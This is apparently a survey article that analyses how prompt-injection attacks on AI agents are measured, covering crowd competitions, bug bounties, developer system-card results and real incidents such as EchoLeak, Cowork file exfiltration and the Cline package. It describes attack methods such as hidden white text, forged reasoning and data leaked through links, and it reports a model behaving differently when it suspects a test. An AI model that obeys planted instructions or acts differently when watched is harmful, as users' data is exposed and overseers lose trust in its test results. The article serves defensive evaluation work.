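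Capability alone is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the larger models resisted better. The researchers conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability. The results fit this conclusion, but the competition could not test it directly.

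### Which attacks carry over to other models

Attackers can't always practise on the model they want to hijack, so it matters whether an attack found on one model works on another. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine per model-scenario pair, on all 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
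|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks developed against weaker models rarely worked on resistant ones. The same pattern appeared in the earlier Agent Red Teaming competition. The researchers suggest that breaking a well-trained model requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness that other models share.

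Part of the pattern may be due to the scenarios rather than the attacks. Only 44 of the attacks came from successful hijackings of Claude Opus 4.5, all in the few scenarios where anyone had hijacked it. Those scenarios were probably easy to attack on any model. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenarios would show how much of the effect is due to the attacks themselves. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on the next, which makes attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them independently.

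Testers can learn little about a strong model's robustness from attacks collected from weak models. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but most of the full set came from more vulnerable models, including 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan released publicly are a clear example, because it chose ones that had failed on every closed model.

Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found one family of 63 that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks present the conversation as a simulated world with a control panel, so that the planted text looks like a privileged setting. The researchers see the family's success across scenarios and models as a sign of a shared weakness in how models learn to follow instructions.

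That is plausible, but one participant wrote all 63 scenarios, so their number partly reflects how persistently that person reused the template. The count also excludes the times the template failed. Across the competition, attempts that framed the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the average for all attempts. The most successful of the 27 strategies, forging text in the style of the model's own reasoning, succeeded 4.3% of the time. This fits the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which the model internally represented such text as reasoning regardless of how it was labeled.

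Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time, about as often as for some of the most vulnerable models. The failures are unsurprising because the competition evaluated each attack only once per model and the collection kept only successes. Among so many attempts, some attacks that usually fail will succeed by luck. The collection therefore mixes reliable attacks with lucky ones, and anyone building a benchmark from such a collection should first run each attack several times.

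### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". Several features of the Arena favour the attacker. A real attacker seldom sees the conversation or knows the exact tool call to aim for, and can't be sure the agent will read the planted text. The organisers also asked companies to switch off filters that normally protect their models. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to hijack. Against Kimi K2, 35% of the collected attacks succeeded without extended reasoning and 30% with it.

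These are reasons to think a given attacker would do worse in the real world than in the Arena. The published rates still aren't an upper bound, because they average over every attempt by 464 people of very different skill, including early drafts and careless guesses. An attacker with a private copy of the agent can test texts on it and send only one that has worked. When the researchers reran such texts against Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scenario, the texts succeeded at least half the time, roughly a hundred times the published rate of 0.5%.

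The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. If the attacker only needs the agent to send out a file and doesn't care whether the user finds out, the relevant figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to 2% than 0.5%, even averaged over all attempts.

The Arena's rates are better read as a crowd's average success under conditions that favor attackers. They are useful for comparing models, and the successes prove that particular attacks exist. The rates don't measure how often agents meet such attacks in ordinary use, or how well an agent would hold up over several turns.

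### A crowd compared with a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports both automated and human attacks, which allows a more direct comparison between them. In its competition, more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo scenarios on ten models and against five defences. The organisers ran the same scenario with and without each defence, and participants did not know that a defence might be present. Whoever found the shortest working attack in each challenge won $200, which encouraged people to keep improving on one another's texts.

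The success rates per submission are hard to interpret. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, run without extended reasoning:

| Defence | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |

Three of the five defences appear to have made the agent easier to hijack. That is very unlikely for PromptGuard and Protect AI, which only screen text for attacks. More likely, participants reused attacks they had developed on the undefended version, or the better attackers spent more time on the defended one. When people choose where and when to attack, the success rate per submission is a poor measure of how much a defence helps.

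A fairer comparison uses the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both the participants and the search program attacked. At least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries each. However, up to several hundred people could attack each combination, and the search ran only once on each. Running it several times would probably have narrowed the gap, since its results vary a lot between runs.

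Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two combinations more than the automated search, which did better than the other two people. The results are good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that a single automated search misses, but much weaker evidence that a skilled individual does better than the search, especially since people did not spend equal effort on each scenario.

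The researchers recommend that companies give human attackers the details of any defence. Because the participants here did not have those details, the organisers did not test the strongest version of the human attack. The participants still got past every defence.

### Bounties on newer models and real products

A bug bounty pays people for each weakness they report. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran one for a week before the release of Claude Sonnet 5, with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, which removed the incentive to submit many rewordings of the same attack.

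Attacks succeeded in 0.19% of attempts (about one in 530) on both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which tied for the lowest rate. The rate was 1.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% (one in seven) for the most vulnerable model. Anthropic tested its own models without the safeguards in its products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers use them, possibly with safeguards. If this difference had any effect, it would have raised the Claude models' rates relative to the others.

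The results by surface show how little a tie in the overall rate can mean:

| Surface (scenarios) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (4) | 0.83% | 0% | 0.35% |
| Coding (4) | 3.3% | 0.41% | 0.1% |
| Computer use (3) | 0.45% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did better in tool use and Claude Sonnet 5 did better in coding, but each surface had only three or four scenarios, so one weak scenario could account for either difference. The two models differed much more clearly against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier models. In a different set of coding scenarios, with both models using extended reasoning, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.31% on Claude Sonnet 5. The crowd's average against Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.41%, which is another reason not to treat a crowd's average as a limit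 on what an attacker can achieve.

Other programmes test complete products. Gray Swan has held further rounds of the Arena through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it has also added a three-week bounty on the agent software that companies sell. The bounty should measure how much protection the software around the model adds, which the first Arena could not measure.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a permanent bounty for attacks that hijack its browser and other agents. A report qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easier to verify and directs engineers to reliable attacks, but it would exclude some of the Arena's successes. It also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which are still dangerous if the attacker can send them to thousands of users. Because a permanent bounty has no fixed number of attempts, a month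 with few reports could mean that the product is secure or that few people tried to attack it.

A public challenge in which every attack fails can be just as hard to interpret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by emailing it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and a few lines in its prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to email content. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If they had been independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%.

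That limit applies at most to this agent, secret and prompt, and to attackers who made about three attempts each, whereas participants in the Arena averaged 585 attempts. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

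## What developers report about their own agents before release

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards give separate injection results for coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards, counted both by attempt and by scenario. But Anthropic chooses most of the tests and sells the product being tested. Its cards from July and September 2026 give quite different figures for the same model, Claude Opus 5, largely because the tests had changed.

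### How Anthropic tests an agent

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the new model in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For browsing, Anthropic built its own test from attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. It chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

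The tests cover two safeguards. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode combines the two, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with the probes alone, and browsing with auto mode.

These are the July results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, meaning that the model reasons at length before it acts:

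| Surface | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Coding and computer use had nearly the same success rate per attempt, but the successes in coding, about 45, were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 in computer use came from one. Shade succeeded in 7.5% of its attempts in that scenario. Browsing had the highest rate per attempt because a few environments were very weak. In the environments where any attack worked, about 43% of attempts succeeded. More environments might have failed if the attacker had made 200 attempts instead of ten.

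### Zero out of 129

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a possible solution to the problem. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed is 3/129, or about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each environment are not independent. Anthropic also recorded zero successes with thinking labelled as off, but it used the same 129 environments, so that result adds little evidence.

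The 2.3% limit applies only to attacks and websites like those in the test. In its September card, Anthropic says testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied them to newer ones. It does not describe anyone revising the attacks to get past auto mode. Many of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also looked nearly perfect until someone revised the attacks to get past them.

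The older models provide better evidence that auto mode works, because more attacks succeeded against them without safeguards. With auto mode, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of the 129 environments, down from 81. For Claude Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to zero. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions in this test or how often the agent finished the user's task, so auto mode's effect on usefulness is unknown.

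### Why the September figures differ

The September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of models for general use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that this was also true of earlier versions.

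For comparison, Anthropic included new results for Opus 5. The table shows its results without probes or auto mode.

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks; fallback to an older model |
| Coding, thinking on | 0.56% | 2.68% | Fallback |
| Coding, thinking off | 0.41% | 3.61% | Fallback; corrected thinking setting |
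| Computer use, thinking on | 0.54% | 0.18% | Fallback |
| Computer use, thinking off | 0.39% | 3.57% | Fallback; corrected thinking setting |
| Browsing, thinking on | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 environments instead of 129; fallback |

Between the two cards, the Gray Swan benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. If Opus 5's rate in the original scenarios stayed at 2.0%, a rate of about 13.5% in the nine new ones would account for the whole rise. The new attacks may also have worked in the original scenarios, but Anthropic does not report the two groups separately. Either way, the July benchmark contained fewer of the attacks that work on Opus 5, so the higher figure is not evidence that the model became weaker.

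Fallback is a side effect of a safeguard against misuse. When a classifier flags a request as involving hacking or dangerous biology, an older model answers instead. Anthropic tested its models without this mechanism in July but left it on in September, partly because it now requires outside testers to do so and partly because customers encounter fallback too.

In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts. If both models had kept their July rates, attacks on this mixture would have succeeded about 4.2% of the time. The reported rate was 2.68%, so fallback to Opus 4.8 is more than enough to explain the rise.

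Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a change in the default settings had switched it on. This error affected the rows with thinking off, but not the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. In computer use, it was probably the main cause of the increase from 0.39% to 3.57%, since the rate with thinking on did not rise when Anthropic included fallback. In the July figures, Opus 5 appeared to resist attacks equally well with and without thinking because both sets of runs had used it. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, the corrected computer-use rate with thinking off was lower, at 4.86% instead of 6.04%.

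### How a safeguard can make hijacking easier

Fallback had a much larger effect on the Fable models. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The attack success rates, 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and 9.70% for Fable 5, therefore mostly measure the older Opus 4.8, and a customer who paid for a Fable model would have had roughly Opus 4.8's resistance to these attacks. In July, the same kind of test without fallback gave a rate of 0.45% for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.

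None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. This is weak evidence about the model, because those requests had not triggered the classifier. The attacks that did trigger it may have been more dangerous, and Fable 5.1 was not tested on them.

Browsing shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Without probes or auto mode, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and 20 of those successes came through Opus 4.8, which handled only 11% of attempts. That works out to a success rate of about 17% for attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and about 1% for those that stayed with Fable 5.1, though the two groups again contained different requests. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 environments, which gives an upper limit of 2.7% of scenarios. One attempt on Fable 5 succeeded, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic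 checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Falling back to an older model makes sense when the user is the threat, since the older model is less able to help with a cyberattack, but it makes less sense when the user is the victim. An attacker might be able to trigger the fallback by planting text that looks like hacking. Anthropic doesn't report anyone doing this, but says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

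### Two very different results for Fable 5.1

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. Single attempts succeeded far more often in the Shade coding test (9.26%) than on the Gray Swan benchmark (0.1%).

Fallback explains some of the gap between the two tests, since Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered about half of the coding requests in the benchmark and 95% of them in the Shade test. But attacks that reached a fallback model also succeeded more than a hundred times as often in the Shade test, in 9.77% of attempts compared with one of 1,653 benchmark runs. Most of the gap therefore comes from the attacks. The benchmark reuses texts that worked in competitions, while Shade had practised on these same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 may have been one of those models or closely related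 to them.

The two tests also differ on where Fable 5.1 is weakest. In the benchmark, its weakest area was computer use, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 computer-use attempts. A customer who read only one of these results could easily put restrictions on the wrong agent.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

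Gray Swan has since trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows only results with thinking on.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
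| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. Some of the successful attacks on it may have come through a fallback model, but Anthropic confirms that others worked on Opus 5 itself. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijacking.

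The probes prevented about 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about 19% of those against Sonnet 5. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The attacks that still worked on Sonnet 5 may have been the ones that look least like instructions, which would make them harder for a probe to detect.

The probes also made each attempt to hijack Opus 5 about a fifth as likely to succeed, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore only delay an attacker who can keep trying.

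Anthropic reasonably calls this a stress test with a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt. The coding figures also exclude the classifier on outgoing tool calls, which is part of auto mode, now the default in Claude Code. The rates against a default installation would probably be lower, but Anthropic gives auto-mode results only for browsing, so the size of the difference is unknown.

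Because Shade trains on older models, it has already encountered the test scenarios, which raises its success rate. But it may miss weaknesses specific to the new model, which lowers the rate. July's 0.56% for Opus 5 seems to be low because of such missed weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't name the models used to train either version of Shade, so readers can't tell how much of the later increase came from longer training and how much from training on newer models.

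It would help if Gray Swan trained Shade on some scenarios and tested it on others, as CAISI did with its human-written attacks, to find out whether Shade's methods work outside the 40 cases it has been trained on. Gray Swan could also continue training Shade against the new model before release, which would be closer to what a determined attacker with an account could do.

### Leaving out models that people attacked

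In the September card, Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks. Participants often tailor their attacks to a particular model, so targeted models tend to do worse than others. In July, Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in the comparison but noted that its result was not directly comparable for this reason.

The exclusion makes the ranking fairer, but it also means that every reported figure measures how well attacks transfer from other models. No one in the competitions was trying to hijack Fable 5.1. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks developed on weaker models seldom work on resistant ones. Gray Swan partly compensates by selecting attacks that worked on several models. Even so, a low score shows that a model resists attacks developed on other models, which is easier than resisting attacks developed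 against it directly.

Having people attack the model directly could fill this gap, but Anthropic released Opus 5 while its bug bounty was still being set up. Earlier system cards included results from a live bounty on the latest model. Customers who chose Opus 5 in July therefore had no results from direct human attacks on it.

Some companies keep using a model long after its successor appears. When developers drop older models from their reports, these companies can no longer see how their model performs against the latest attacks.

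Comparisons with other companies' models also need care. In July, the most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. In September it was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested these models as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards, but tested Claude models without their injection probes. This difference should put Claude at a disadvantage, so its lead on this benchmark is probably real. However, the benchmark's attacks come from one company's competitions, and no results have been published for other companies' models against Shade, which is a stronger attacker.

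### Later Claude models

In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5.

The card's summary adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. This may concern text that users paste into their messages, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things the model handles differently. Damianakis and Psounis describe the same weakness in early versions of a Claude model. If the weakness does involve pasted text, a test that plants text only in tool results would miss it.

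The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. It resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's most capable models, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of computer use, the surface where Fable 5.1 was weakest.

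Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again includes a section on injection. The same card also makes it unclear how far to trust any test of these models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and let that affect what it did, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's alignment audit, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

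The audit doesn't measure injection, so the 43% figure can't be applied directly to injection tests. But Li, Chew and colleagues found that agents were harder to hijack when given a hint that they were being tested. If Claude models recognise injection tests as often as they recognise the audit, their published hijacking rates are probably too low. Anthropic could check this by adding the same kind of hint to its own tests.

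### What other developers publish

Other companies have published fewer results that can be compared across releases. An early 2026 VentureBeat article described Anthropic as the only developer that published numbers on prompt injection. OpenAI has since published several for GPT-5.6, though it gave none in its account of hardening the Atlas browser. Google has published some for Gemini 2.5.

The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) come from offline tests unless OpenAI notes otherwise, so they may not apply to the product that customers use.

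The results reported for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on who chose the attacks. OpenAI reported that none of the attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked on it. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, whose results Anthropic published in July, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and in 43.9% against Luna. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark used new scenarios and attacks, but each company published the result that favoured its own models.

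### The developer's interest in the result

A developer can influence its results without falsifying anything, because it decides which attacker to use, when to retire a test, which safeguards to switch on and which models to include in the table. Anthropic accurately introduces Fable 5.1 as its most robust Fable-class model, but Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did better in the browsing test without safeguards (0.28% against 2.64%) and in both coding tests without probes. A company announcing an upgrade would naturally compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, though a customer choosing an agent to read untrusted web pages would want the comparison with Sonnet 5.

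Anthropic has also published unfavorable results about its own models. It reported a 90.93% attack success rate against a model it had released two months earlier, made the test that produced this figure its main coding benchmark from then on, and disclosed an error in figures it had already published. If it had only wanted good numbers, it could have kept using the older version of Shade, against which its models did far better.

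Neither card's injection section includes confidence intervals, the number of successes in each scenario, or how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary work. Without the counts for each scenario, an outsider can't tell whether the stronger Shade's 12.80% success rate against Fable 5.1 with probes comes from a few scenarios where the agent is very weak or from moderate weakness in most of them. Gray Swan runs both the benchmark and Shade, so it has this information and could publish it without releasing any attack text.

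## What attacks on agents in use have shown

Attacks on products in use can reveal faults that developers' tests don't cover, such as software trusting a network address too readily. Most published cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attack accounts they control and report the flaw. In a few, someone attacked a product without permission.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work by searching their email and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak this material. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published the attack, named EchoLeak, on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

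In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker controlled only the text of an email. Once Copilot had retrieved the email alongside private material, the planted instruction could make Copilot send that material out. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) explains that in such leaks the model usually writes the private data into the web address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks. EchoLeak worked without a click. It also got past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's injection classifier and link removal, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*.

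The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

A test like AgentDojo could have shown that the model obeys text in an email. It would probably have missed the leak, because its programs check for changes such as a sent message, whereas this data left through a link. Finding the whole attack required the complete product, with its classifier and link removal switched on.

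### Files that left by approved routes

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes a way to steal files through the agent.

In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of property files and uploads a document found online that claims to teach Claude how to analyse them but also contains an instruction in tiny white letters. When the user asks for the analysis, Cowork sends the largest available file to Anthropic's upload service using the attacker's access key, so the file arrives in the attacker's account. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most of the internet but allows Anthropic's address. The user never has to approve anything. The stolen file contains financial details and parts of social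 security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration and also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different scenario. It doesn't report how many attempts it made in either case, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Rerunning his attack on Cowork before release would have exposed the problem. A test in a simulated office would have exposed it only if the simulation copied the product's list of permitted addresses.

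PromptArmor later found a similar gap in Microsoft's agent, described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Copilot Cowork approved some emails and Teams messages automatically. A planted instruction made it send a message containing images whose web addresses included working download links to the user's files. The images passed those links to the attacker's server. According to a summary on daily.dev, the attack succeeded in all five trials, though that result is still reasonably compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The attack is more dangerous in scheduled tasks because nobody is watching them run.

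### A bank transfer and an encrypted web page

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the assistant in a bank's app. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts an instruction for the assistant in the payment description. When the victim asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and can present a personalised phishing message in the app.

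This was also a demonstration. The attack works by deceiving the user, so a test that only checked the account for unauthorised payments would have recorded no harm. To detect the attack, the judge would have to read the assistant's reply.

In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported an attack on Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. The attacker puts encrypted instructions and the decryption key on a web page. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, it decrypts and follows the instructions, sending the user's personal data to the attacker's address. The encryption hides the instructions from filters that inspect the page beforehand. Grok's developer had known about the attack since June, but it still worked when the article appeared.

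Fixed attacks in plain language would have missed this. Lee and colleagues' split instructions come closer, since they also hide the command from filters.

### The Cline package

In February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an altered version of Cline, a popular coding agent. This is the best-documented case of an apparent injection attack that reached real users.

Cline's developers had set up an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort GitHub issues, which are reports that anyone with an account can file, and had given it a command line. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an attacker could write an issue title that led the agent to install a package that ran the attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that a nightly release job would later load, and that job had access to the keys for publishing Cline.

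Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful reply to several follow-up messages. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public post on 9 February, but then deleted the wrong key. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an unauthorised party used the remaining key on 17 February to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a figure of about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been automated.

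Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that an unknown person had opened in late January, before Khan's post. The issue's title closely resembled one from a public copy of Cline's code where Khan had been testing. The same account had tried a different attack on another company's test project a day earlier. Bargury concludes that the evidence fits a bug hunter's demonstration better than a criminal campaign. The added program was legitimate software, and Cline found no stolen user data.

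The link between that title and the stolen key is an inference from timing and from traces of tampering in the nightly builds. The inference is strong because, in Khan's earlier tests on a copy of the project, the agent had run the planted code every time.

Existing tests cover parts of this attack. CAISI tests whether an agent will download and run an untrusted program, and INFUSE includes poisoned packages, but both cover only the agent's own environment. The sorting agent could only read Cline's code and edit issues, but an attacker could reach the publishing key through storage that the agent's job shared with the publishing job. A tester who judged the danger by the agent's permissions would have underestimated it.

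### Ten runs with Fable 5

A researcher using the name veganmosfet tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code in July 2026 and reported both failures and successes. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the user asks for a summary of a project that contains only a text file. The file sets a puzzle that leads the agent through a series of web pages. At one step, the agent inspects a harmless program and then runs it. The next step offers a similar program with a five-second limit, but this one contains the attacker's code, which only opened the calculator in the test.

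| Outcome of ten fresh sessions | Runs |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 ran the attacker's code without inspecting it | 4 |
| A safety classifier switched the session to Opus, and the run stopped | 4 |
| Fable 5 found the malicious code and refused | 2 |

The success rate of 40% has a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. Among only the six runs that stayed with Fable 5, the rate is 67%, with an even wider interval. veganmosfet also found that Claude Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably than Fable 5, so some of the four stopped runs might have ended in a hijacking had they continued. In an earlier post, the same researcher had deliberately exploited the switch to an older model, a danger that Anthropic's own fallback figures had suggested.

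Anthropic reported a far lower rate, 0.45%, for coding attacks on Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, but that figure averages over an automated attacker's attempts, while veganmosfet refined one attack before measuring it. The user had also switched off permission prompts, and veganmosfet says that running Claude Code in a sandbox would mostly solve the problem. The ten runs show that a patient person could hijack this model in a real product, but not how often other attacks would work.

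A test that planted one complete instruction would have missed this attack, which depends on the agent judging the first program to be safe. Multi-step scenarios could catch it if they also let the attacker control how the web pages respond.

### Planted text on public websites

Several groups have searched the web for injections that other people planted. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000. The categories below overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

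| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Website operators, rather than criminals, planted about 80% of these texts on their own sites, often to keep data collectors away. Only 1.4% came from user contributions such as comments, which Liao and colleagues treat as the realistic route. The scan largely missed social media and pages behind a login, so this low share doesn't show that comments are safe.

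The count is also a poor measure of new activity, because about two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Just over half of the injections were in response headers, the technical information sent along with a page, and many browsing agents never pass these headers to the model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the page came as plain text and 0.2% when it came as the raw server response, partly because the raw version was too long for some models. Converting a page to plain text removes headers and comments, so some of the plain-text runs probably contained no injection, and the rate among those that did would be higher.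 In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

Google ran a similar search on monthly archives of two to three billion pages and published the results in April 2026. A program looked for typical phrases, Gemini classified the matches and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Among the real injections, Google found pranks, advertising and a small number of attempts at data theft, none of them advanced. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

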